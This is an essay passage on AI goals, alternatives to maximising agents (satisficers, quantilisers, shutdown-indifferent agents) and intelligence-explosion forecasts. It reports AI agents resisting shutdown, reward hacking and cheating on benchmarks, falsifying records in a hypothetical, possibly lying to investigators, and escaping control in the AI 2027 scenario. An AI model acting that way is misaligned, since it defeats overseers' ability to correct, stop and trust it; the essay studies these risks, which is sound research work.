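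Not all of the agents were trying to maximise their own results. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), some accepted failure for themselves to help the group. The magazine also reports that the investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved in the attack to analyse the records, and weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. OpenAI's earlier experiments on cheating showed that an agent's written reasoning may not reveal the real cause of its actions either.

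Harm on this scale doesn't require an agent with one stable goal. Suppose a bus company asks an AI agent to reduce the number of recorded late arrivals over the next month. The agent might look for a password to the timing records, change the entries, and put off a restart that would interrupt its work. The following month, the company could use the same model to answer complaints, and it might do so without trying to reduce late arrivals at all. Bostrom's argument about useful means still applies to the first month, because the agent only has to pursue its goal effectively until the task ends. Its preferences don't have to withstand every money pump.

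An agent whose goal lasted beyond the task would be more dangerous, because it would have reasons to resist retraining, to behave well until it had a chance to act, and to cooperate with copies of itself working on other jobs. Many takeover forecasts depend on such behaviour. The orthogonality thesis implies that it is possible, and Tarsney's results make it more plausible for an expected-utility maximiser that could gain nearly absolute power. But neither gives a reason to think that every capable system will be an agent with lasting goals, and the coherence arguments don't either. Language models' consistent answers about what they prefer are weak evidence for that claim as long as those preferences have so little effect on what the models do.

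How much the two kinds of goal differ also depends on how long the task is. An agent that has an hour to fix a program gains little from acquiring money or preventing changes to its goal. If a company gives an agent a two-year project, both could be useful for most of that time, even if the agent would stop pursuing the goal when the project ended.

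## AI designs that do not maximise

An agent that looks for the best way to complete a two-year project has a reason to stay switched on until the project ends. Researchers have proposed several designs that choose actions in other ways and might not have this reason. Some have done well in computer games or small language models, AI companies already use one, and others are still only theoretical.

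### Settling for good enough

The simplest replacement for a maximiser is a satisficer, which applies Simon's rule of taking an option that meets a set standard. Suppose a bus company asks an AI agent to ensure that no more than 5 per cent of buses are late according to its records. The agent has three plans:

| Plan | Buses recorded as late |
|---|---|
| Allow more time between stops | 4% |
| Keep spare buses ready | 3% |
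| Edit the timing records | 0% |

A maximiser edits the records. A satisficer might too, because all three plans meet the standard and its rule doesn't rank them. If it takes the first acceptable plan it finds, its choice depends on the order in which it searches. A program that considers short plans first may well come to editing the records first, since changing a file takes fewer steps than buying buses.

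Uncertainty makes this worse, because either honest plan could miss the target in a snowy winter, while edited records would always meet it. If the designers tell the agent to make success as likely as possible, it becomes a maximiser of the probability of success. A satisficer could also meet the standard by setting up another program that maximises punctuality. Satisficing therefore guarantees only that the agent's choice meets the stated standard, provided its predictions are right.

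A designer can add more standards, such as limits on spending and on access to files. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) does this by setting targets for the expected values of several measures. These targets rule out some extreme plans, but a bus service that runs on time for half its trips and 20 minutes late for the rest would still meet a target of 10 minutes' average delay. The targets also set no limits on anything the designer didn't measure.

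Fixed standards may work better for people. A reader of *When to use quantilization* suggests paying teachers a bonus if their pupils' test scores pass a threshold, instead of paying more for every extra mark. Good teachers who care about teaching could then earn the bonus without drilling pupils for the test. This works only because those teachers care about something besides the bonus, which the bus company's agent may not.

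### Quantilisers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a design that limits how far an agent can depart from ordinary behaviour. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives her example of a maximiser that trades shares for profit without regard to whether it crashes the market. Her alternative, the quantiliser, works like this:

1. Start with a distribution $D$ of ordinary actions, such as what human managers would do and how often.
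2. Rank the actions by their score on the objective.
3. Keep the top fraction $q$, measured by how often people take the actions.
4. Choose one of these at random, in proportion to how often people take it.

Since the agent discards the other actions and scales up the rest, it takes any action at most $1/q$ times as often as people do. If $h(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, then

$$E[\text{harm}] \le \sum_a \frac{D(a)}{q}\,h(a) = \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm of ordinary behaviour}$$

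Suppose a bus company's managers are equally likely to choose any of 1,000 cost-cutting plans, which save from £10 to £10,000 in steps of £10. The plan that saves the most skips brake inspections and causes £1 million of harm that the objective leaves out. The other plans are harmless, so the managers' ordinary behaviour has an expected harm of £1,000.

| Fraction $q$ | Plans it chooses from | Average saving | Expected harm | Saving minus harm |
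|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitates managers) | 1,000 | £5,005 | £1,000 | £4,005 |
| 0.5 | 500 | £7,505 | £2,000 | £5,505 |
| 0.1 | 100 | £9,505 | £10,000 | −£495 |
| 0.001 (maximises) | 1 | £10,000 | £1,000,000 | −£990,000 |

The harm in each row is exactly $1/q$ times £1,000, because the dangerous plan scores highest and is always among those the agent keeps. If it scored below the cut-off, the agent would never choose it. Taylor also proved that, for a given limit on the expected harm, no other rule gets a higher average score.

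The guarantee is useful only if the designer knows roughly how harmful ordinary behaviour is. If the dangerous plan cost £10 million, imitation would lose about £5,000 on average, and a quantiliser with $q$ at 0.5 more. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) leaves open when an agent could find a suitable cut-off as it learns.

The limit also weakens when an agent makes many separate choices. Suppose a disaster requires three unusual steps, and people take each one once in 1,000 attempts. They would then cause the disaster once in a billion attempts. An agent that quantilises each step with $q$ at 0.01 could take each one up to 100 times as often, and so cause the disaster up to once in 1,000 attempts. Designers can avoid this by quantilising whole plans, but then they need a distribution of plans.

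*Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. It compares quantilising to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is safe only if most apples are good. A school that appoints a random applicant from the top tenth gains little protection if every applicant has rehearsed one perfect lesson. Ordinary behaviour may also include a lot of power-seeking. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes quantilisers in its analysis of decision rules that can tend towards seeking power. If 90 of 100 equally common plans would give an agent more control over a company's computers, a quantiliser with a random goal will usually choose one of the 90.

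*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) showed that quantilization's guarantee depends on the kind of error in the objective. The guarantee holds when actions can be much worse than their scores suggest but not much better. If they can be much better but only slightly worse, either imitating people or maximising gives the best guarantee. If there is no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

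Carey tested quantilisers in three computer games with flawed objectives:

- Mountain Car: the player should drive a car out of a valley to a finishing line quickly, but the objective rewarded being far to the right.
- Hopper: a one-legged robot should hop forwards without falling, but the objective rewarded leaning forwards.
- Video Pinball: the player should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the objective counted points from trapped balls too.

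The quantilisers learned from the recordings of people playing that scored highest on the flawed objective. In all three games they did better by the true standard than a system that maximised the objective. The maximising robot, for example, leaned forwards and fell over. But imitating all the recordings worked slightly better than quantilising in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. A quantiliser clearly beat imitation only in Hopper, although Video Pinball was the only game where the guarantee applied. Carey suggests that learning from a limited number of recordings may explain some of the gap between theory and results.

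*A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (Laidlaw, 2025) presents a related method that pursues an imperfect objective while staying close to some reference behaviour, and reports that it outperformed existing methods in realistic simulations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more pessimistic about making an agent optimise less in general, because this makes it worse at everything it does. It favours limiting how far into the future training counts the consequences of an action. For instance, a language model that writes tests for a program and then writes the program can learn to set itself easy tests. With short-sighted training, the model still maximises, but over one step at a time, so what it learns about writing tests depends on an overseer's approval of them and not on its later success.

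### Agents that don't mind when they stop

Elliott Thornley, who argued that an agent can avoid exploitation without a complete ranking, wants to use gaps in an agent's preferences to make the agent safe to switch off. In his proposal, an agent has preferences between two courses of events only if it runs for the same length of time in both. For example, it prefers a good report after one month to a bad one after one month, but has no preference between either and any report after two months. This resembles the choice between law and music, where a pay rise improves one career without making it better than the other.

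Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each running time is. The design therefore keeps most of the apparatus of optimisation and removes one motive. Suppose an agent is writing a legal summary and can spend some of its effort on making a later shutdown more likely:

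| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if early | Score if late | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Interfere | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An ordinary maximiser interferes with shutdown because this raises its expected score. Thornley's agent compares the scores for each running time separately. Interfering lowers the score by 2 points in both cases, so the agent does not interfere.

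To train such agents, researchers put them in the same situation many times and reduce the reward for running times they have already chosen often. The reward in round $i$ is

$$\lambda^{\,n-(i-1)/k} \times \frac{\text{score}}{\text{best possible score for that running time}}$$

where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, $k$ is the number of available running times, and $n$ is how often the agent has already chosen this one. With $\lambda$ at 0.9 and two running times, an agent that has chosen the long one in six of eight rounds multiplies its next reward by 0.81 if it does so again, and by about 1.23 if it chooses the short one. It earns most by choosing each about half the time and doing the best work it can in the time chosen.

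Thornley, Roman and colleagues first tried this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using simple agents that collected coins on a grid. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended it to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They later found that the order of the options had influenced some of the language models' answers, so they repeated those experiments with larger models and the options in random order. The corrected results, in *Towards shutdownable agents* (October 2026), include 500 choices like the one about the legal summary. The table shows how often each model chose to interfere.

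| Model | Before training | After ordinary training | After Thornley's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 81% | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 99% | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 81% | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 93% | 94% | 75% |

Training reduced interference in every model, but all four still interfered in most cases. When interfering would raise the expected score only slightly, two of the models did so less than half the time. This is evidence that training did more than make their answers more random, since randomness alone would push the rates towards 50 per cent but not below it. However, the models were answering written questions, and nobody has shown that a capable agent trained this way would accept shutdown during real work.

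Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the design wastes opportunities. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short run or 99 in a long one. A maximiser chooses the long run, while Thornley's agent chooses each half the time and averages 50 coins. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness gives both agents the maximum score because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. They acknowledge this, and Thornley argues that his agents can still be useful in the ordinary sense, but they have not tested that claim yet. Such an agent might also make no effort to prevent a power cut that would end its work.

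Thorstad doubts that the evidence of resistance to shutdown justifies accepting such a drawback. In an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, three of thirteen models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs to finish some mathematics problems. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply. These results suggest that unclear instructions caused much of the resistance. But Thornley intends his design as a failsafe for agents whose goals have gone wrong, and such an agent might understand the instruction and still resist.

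The failsafe is limited too, because an agent that accepts shutdown can do harm before anyone presses the button. The condition on its preferences also doesn't stop it from creating other agents if doing so would help no matter how long it ran. The agent's designers reply that exact copies would accept shutdown too, and that the agent wouldn't give up anything to hide them from people who might switch it off.

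### Acting appropriately

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Joel Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from how people follow norms. They build on the political scientist James March's idea that people often decide by asking what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what such a person does in such a situation. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service assistant, even with the same facts and the same user.

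On this account, an agent chooses by completing a familiar pattern instead of scoring the consequences of every action. Language models suit this approach because they learn to continue a text in a way that fits what came before. Norms can also exclude an action before the agent compares its benefits. A bus company's AI assistant that sees itself as a record-keeper would not consider falsifying the records, however much that improved the punctuality figures.

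Leibo and colleagues' theory of behaviour offers no guarantee like Taylor's. An agent may misread the situation, as when a user persuades a chatbot that a dangerous request is part of a play, and some situations are too new to have norms. A community can also approve of cruel or dishonest behaviour. Participants in Grietzer's practices can criticise and improve their standards, whereas a norm may survive simply because people punish those who break it. The theory comes with advice for AI developers, but not a finished design that others can test as a whole.

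In practice, AI companies have described the character they want a model to have. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that mostly explains values and reasons, because the company prefers good judgement to a long list of rules. The constitution also sets a few absolute limits, such as never helping anyone to build weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude is supposed to treat these limits as boundaries on what it may do, rather than weigh them against benefits. They don't require Claude to do whatever it can to stop other people from building such weapons, so it can always comply by refusing to act.

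Anthropic uses the constitution to produce training examples and rank possible answers. Companies already deploy models trained this way. However, a model's good behaviour doesn't show how much the constitution contributed, because the model also learned from human writing and other training. Describing a character also doesn't guarantee that training will produce it.

### Can optimisation produce a system that follows norms?

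Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that no training of this kind can succeed. On this account, a system that genuinely responds to norms must meet two conditions. It must treat some boundaries as absolute instead of trading them off, and it must be able to stop when it is about to cross one, even if continuing has the highest expected value. The argument that language models can't meet them has three steps:

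1. Training from human feedback combines accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into a single reward.
2. Training adjusts the model to maximise that reward.
3. The finished model therefore does nothing but maximise, so it can only trade boundaries off and can never stop because a norm requires it.

A program chosen by an optimiser need not be an optimiser itself. Suppose engineers use an optimiser to search millions of programs for the best controller for a bus's doors, scoring each on safety and speed. The winning program might follow the rule "if the bus is moving, keep the doors shut", without weighing safety against speed or calculating a score. Similarly, a language model normally produces its answers without consulting the reward model that helped to train it.

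Sarma considers the objection that natural selection also shaped people by a kind of optimisation. Sarma replies that human beings are "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers". Evolution favoured mechanisms that helped our ancestors to reproduce, but people can act on those mechanisms without trying to maximise reproduction. They can keep a promise, for example, without calculating how it will affect their number of descendants. This reply is correct, but it undermines the third step, because a trained network could likewise execute what it learned without maximising reward.

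Training adjusts a model's behaviour much more directly than natural selection adjusts human behaviour, and people also learn from decades of life with others. A model's behaviour may therefore match its reward more closely than human behaviour matches reproductive fitness. Researchers would have to examine trained models to find out, because knowing that models and people both came from optimisation doesn't settle the question.

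A single reward that combines several values can still set firm boundaries. Sarma imagines a system that gets 100 points for accuracy and will sacrifice it for 101 points of user satisfaction. But if satisfaction is capped at 10 points, the system that scores highest will never make that trade. Designers could also rank the values in strict order, so that the second matters only when options tie on the first. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* argues for utilities of this general kind, in which no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. Sarma says that a strict order still contains a threshold at which the first value becomes tradeable. A true tie-breaking rule has no such threshold, but it lets the smallest difference in the first value override any difference in the second.

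Sarma's evidence of failure is more persuasive than the proof. Models often agree with users' false statements, and carefully worded prompts can get them to answer requests they normally refuse. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case, lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, after it assured them that the cases were real. These failures show that training doesn't reliably produce firm boundaries, but not that it can't, since people also flatter, give in to pressure and make things up. Sarma treats people who do this as failing to use a capacity that models lack. Justifying that difference would require evidence about what happens inside the model, and Sarma accepts that no outside observation could prove that the capacity is present.

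The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. Sarma wants qualified people to check any AI output with serious consequences, and to have enough time to do it properly. Even if a model invented only one citation in 1,000, lawyers would still have a reason to look up every case before filing a brief.

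## Forecasts that treat intelligence as one growing quantity

Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a single score for intelligence. If machines' scores keep rising, forecasters can ask when machines will pass the human score and how fast they will improve after that. Some expect AI systems to take over AI research and improve so quickly that people lose control of events within a few years. Critics reply that intelligence isn't a single quantity, or that having more of it doesn't bring as much power as these forecasters assume.

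### From Good to AI 2027

The British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, set out the basic argument in 1965:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
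4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

A machine that is better at everything comes out ahead however one weighs the activities, so the first step doesn't need a common scale. But saying that progress explodes means comparing the size of one improvement with the size of the next, so the fourth step does. Good also assumed that intelligence would bring power over the world. He called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

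In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom turned the argument into an equation:

$$\text{rate of change in intelligence} = \frac{\text{optimisation power}}{\text{recalcitrance}}$$

Optimisation power here means the skilled effort that people and machines put into improving a system, which is different from Yudkowsky's measure in bits. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose a system starts with 100 points of intelligence, gains 10 points a year at first, and does its own research, so that the effort doubles whenever its intelligence does. The table shows how many years each doubling of its intelligence would take.

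| As intelligence grows, recalcitrance | First doubling | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises in proportion | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| stays the same | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| falls in proportion | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

In the last row, intelligence would become infinite after ten years, while in the first, the system never gains more than 10 points a year, however clever it becomes. We can't use the equation to work out which row is right, because recalcitrance is just a name for how little a system improves for a given effort. The points also have no agreed unit. If someone relabelled 100, 200, 400 and 800 points as 1, 2, 3 and 4, the exponential growth in the middle row would become steady growth.

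Bostrom listed strategy, persuasion, hacking and research as separate abilities, but thought a system good enough at improving itself could acquire the rest. It might then gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, adds dates. In March 2027 a leading company's AI becomes as good as the best human programmers. The company uses it to speed up AI research, and has a superintelligent system by about the end of the year. *AI 2027* measures progress by how many times faster AI research goes with AI's help than without it. A multiplier of 5 means that the company makes five months' progress in one month. This scale is clearer than Bostrom's, but it covers only one kind of work. The scenario also assumes that systems which excel at AI research will soon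 excel at politics and persuasion. In one of its two endings, the AI exploits the rivalry between the United States and China to escape human control.

### Objections to a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017) that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, and a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than anybody, but neither ranks above or below a person overall, so Kelly thought "smarter than humans" had no clear meaning. Good could answer that a machine better than people in every dimension would be smarter by anyone's standards. Kelly expected engineering trade-offs to rule out such a machine, but that is a prediction about technology and could turn out to be wrong.

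François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, objected in the same year that how well a mind solves problems depends on its body, its surroundings and the culture it learns from. He pointed out that people with exceptional IQs rarely solve exceptional problems. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he instead defined intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. By this definition, if two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same level of driving skill, one after 20 lessons and the other after 2,000, the first is more intelligent.

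*The Problem with Intelligence* (Cave, 2020) examines how people have used the idea of intelligence. Aristotle argued that people who lacked reason were slaves by nature. In 1923 the psychologist Carl Brigham used data from tests of 1.75 million US Army recruits to rank what he called racial groups. He later admitted his analysis was baseless, but by then it had contributed to much stricter immigration laws. Cave thinks people who associate intelligence with dominance are more likely to fear superintelligence. That may help explain the fear, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken. For instance, Bostrom's argument that money and computing power help with almost any goal doesn't depend on ranking people by intelligence.

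*Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that calling something intelligent both describes and praises it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform people "at most economically valuable work", which gives no weight to unpaid care. Under one proposed test, a machine would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing whether it could make coffee in an unfamiliar house. A machine could meet any one of these standards and fail the others.

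Psychologists who believe in general intelligence point out that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. They summarise the pattern with a single number called *g*. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that the correlation doesn't show that one underlying ability produces all the scores. Good schooling could raise them all, for example, or each skill could help people learn the others. Similarly, if AI companies use more data and computing power, their models' scores may rise on many tests at once even if no single ability is causing the rise.

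### The ARC tests

Chollet turned his definition into ARC, a series of tests made up of puzzles that most people can solve without special knowledge and that a machine can't solve from memory. The ARC Prize Foundation launched the third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. In it, an AI plays unfamiliar games on a grid without being told the rules or the aim. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people.

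Scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark rose quickly. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 per cent. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the next major model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that passes information between a model and the game. The standard harness is the same for every model and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long. OpenAI had found in July that similar changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. It estimated that the average human tester would have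 scored 48 per cent on those games.

The harness affected GPT-6 Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 per cent through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above the 62.7 per cent it scored through the standard harness at the maximum setting. News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9 per cent through the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent through the standard harness. The fair comparison uses the standard harness for both models, and the rise from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent is still very large.

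The standard harness makes it easier to compare models, while the adapter is closer to how OpenAI's customers use Astra. But the 37-point difference means the score measures the model and software together, so it's misleading to treat it as the intelligence of the model alone.

ARC Prize also reports that it was wrong to guess, before the launch, that AI systems would keep needing more actions than people, even in games they could finish. Through the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average.

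By Chollet's definition this is strong evidence of intelligence, though only within these games. His definition takes earlier experience into account, but the count starts with the first move, so it leaves out everything a model learned in training. People also bring years of experience to the games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games, unlike much of life, have fixed rules and definite endings. It had said before anyone passed the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

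*ARC Prize 2026*, a December news report (Faisal, 2026), gives later results, including a score of 100 per cent for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra through an adapter. Through the standard harness, the model scored 70.3 per cent, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which led with 81.2 per cent. On the older ARC-AGI-2 test, the winning score in the foundation's annual competition rose from 24 per cent in 2025 (the figure ARC Prize gave at the time) to 91 per cent. The foundation's next test is meant to check whether machines can invent new ideas.

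### What a rough scale can support

Forecasters can accept that intelligence has many dimensions and still measure a trend. Economists can use a price index to show that inflation is rising, even though the price level isn't the price of any one thing and statisticians have to choose which goods to include. The research group Epoch AI similarly combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index.

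A robotics test from November 2026 gives an idea of how far this defence works. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes how the company Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. The table compares the robotics scores, out of 100, with the scores on ARC-AGI-3.

| Model | Robot tasks | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness |
|---|---|---|
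| GPT-6 Astra | 46.1 | 62.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 70.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1 | no figure |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 81.2 |

GPT-6.2 Astra is better at controlling robots and Claude Fable 5.2 is better at the games, so ranking them by intelligence requires deciding how much each test matters. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Fable 5.2 also led Artificial Analysis's general index that month. But wherever the table allows a comparison, the newer version of a model beats the older one, so a forecaster who only wants to know whether AI is improving doesn't have to rank the two models.

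An average can also hide large differences between tasks. All nine models got full marks for steering the robot through a warehouse, but none put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they loaded five dishes in total. A laundry therefore can't use a general trend in AI to predict when it will be able to replace its staff.

### Time horizons

METR measures AI progress in hours of human work instead of points. It calculates a model's "time horizon" like this:

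1. Researchers collect tasks, most of them in software, and time skilled people doing them.
2. They run the model on each task several times.
3. They fit a curve that shows how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer.
4. They find the length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

The curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ is how steeply its success rate falls. If $h$ is 2 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model succeeds at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can be trusted with two-hour tasks, and it says nothing about how long the model itself takes.

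In 2025 METR reported that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached roughly an hour. A year later it had difficulty measuring the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol because the model often cheated. The horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. At one doubling every seven months, that difference equals more than two and a half years of progress.

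For someone who wants to delegate work to a model, cheating on a task is the same as failing it. The lower figure is better for that purpose, though it may underestimate what the model could have done honestly. The higher figure counts reward hacking as skill and extrapolates far beyond the data, because METR has few tasks that would take a person longer than a working day. Even 11.3 hours is more than ten times the best model's horizon in early 2025, so the cheating makes this model's exact horizon uncertain but doesn't cast doubt on the general trend.

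### Whether AI research can speed itself up

The forecasters' best reply to the objection about scales is that an intelligence explosion only requires machines to be good enough at AI research, not to surpass people at everything. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the turning point comes when an improvement in a system's research ability contributes enough to later research to outweigh the growing difficulty of further progress, which doesn't require the system to reach any particular level of intelligence.

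Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to measure how close AI companies are to that point. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI makes research more productive, and research produces better algorithms. They ask when this loop would make AI progress accelerate even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing power stayed the same. Slightly simplified, the condition is

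$$r \times a \times b > 1$$

- $r$ is the return to research: the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient if research effort rises by 1 per cent. More efficient algorithms need less computing power to reach the same level of ability.
- $a$ is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. AI that makes researchers more productive counts as extra effort.
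- $b$ is how strongly the index responds to more efficient algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it at 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

They set $r$ at 1 because efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The condition then holds if $a$ is above 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. They estimate $a$ from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, so the loop is too weak to sustain itself. Each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of about 0.6 per cent, followed by ever smaller ones.

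This estimate is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overestimated the benefit. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only 4 per cent per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also think that the gain per point has been rising.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Putting these values into the condition shows that the result is also sensitive to $r$, although the two papers' figures may not be strictly comparable.

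| Return to research ($r$) | Gain per point needed |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15% |
| 1.2 | 13% |
| 1.9 | 8% |

If $r$ were 1.9, the 9 per cent estimate would already be just over the threshold.

The condition does not depend on how Epoch AI defines a point. If Epoch AI gave every model twice as many points, each point would add half as much to research, but doubling efficiency would add twice as many points, so the product of the two would be the same. The objection that intelligence has no natural unit is therefore a serious problem for Bostrom's equation but not for this condition.

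A loop that depends on one kind of skill can still stall. Suppose that training a model takes 100 units of computing power, divided equally between two processes, and AI can improve only the second. If AI cuts the computing power that process needs by a factor of ten, the total falls from 100 to 55. A further tenfold improvement only reduces it to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations "growth spurts". They also distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy, and think a sustained acceleration is more likely to come first in the narrow ones. In that case AI might make great progress in mathematics and programming while remaining bad at much else.

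Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, are more worried. They calculate that if AI took over all AI research, $r$ stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They discuss several things that could get in the way:

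- Each discovery may make the next one harder.
- Experiments need computing power. The limited data suggest that there can be no explosion from software alone if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models, and nobody knows whether they do.
- AI may remain bad at some essential part of research.
- Some steps take time however clever the researchers are. Training a leading model can take three months or more.

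They conclude that an explosion is possible but accept that current gains are below the threshold for one. Good therefore claimed far more than the evidence supports when he wrote "unquestionably".

The companies' own assessments have moved towards the forecasters' view. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that in November 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6.2 Astra as its first publicly released model with a "High" capability for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework defined that level, roughly, as helping each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. A model could be that useful without making the self-improvement loop sustain itself.

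### Slow adoption and social technology

Even an intelligence explosion inside a company would not automatically change the world outside it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that powerful technologies such as electricity took decades to have their full effect because people had to reorganise their work around them. Air traffic control still uses some mid-twentieth-century technology. They think AI will spread in a similar way, and that better designs can't remove the external obstacles to building and using it.

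Data on ordinary firms support them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of over 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4 per cent over the next three.

Unreliability is one reason for firms to be slow to adopt AI. According to OpenAI's figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of the questions in a test of financial and data analysis correctly on all five attempts. An employer who doesn't know in advance which questions the model will reliably get right has to check every answer.

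Adoption has been much faster inside AI companies. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports that AI wrote over 80 per cent of its approved code by May 2026, and that the share of research work AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent within about six months. Anthropic has an interest in these figures, but if they are even roughly right, slow adoption elsewhere won't prevent the research loop from starting. It could still weaken the loop by reducing the revenue that pays for computing power. Public opposition could also weaken the loop, and it contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

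Narayanan and Kapoor's argument also assumes that people decide where AI gets used, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need the company to adopt them. This is the strongest reason to doubt that slow adoption will limit the harm capable systems can do, although it doesn't make their benefits arrive sooner.

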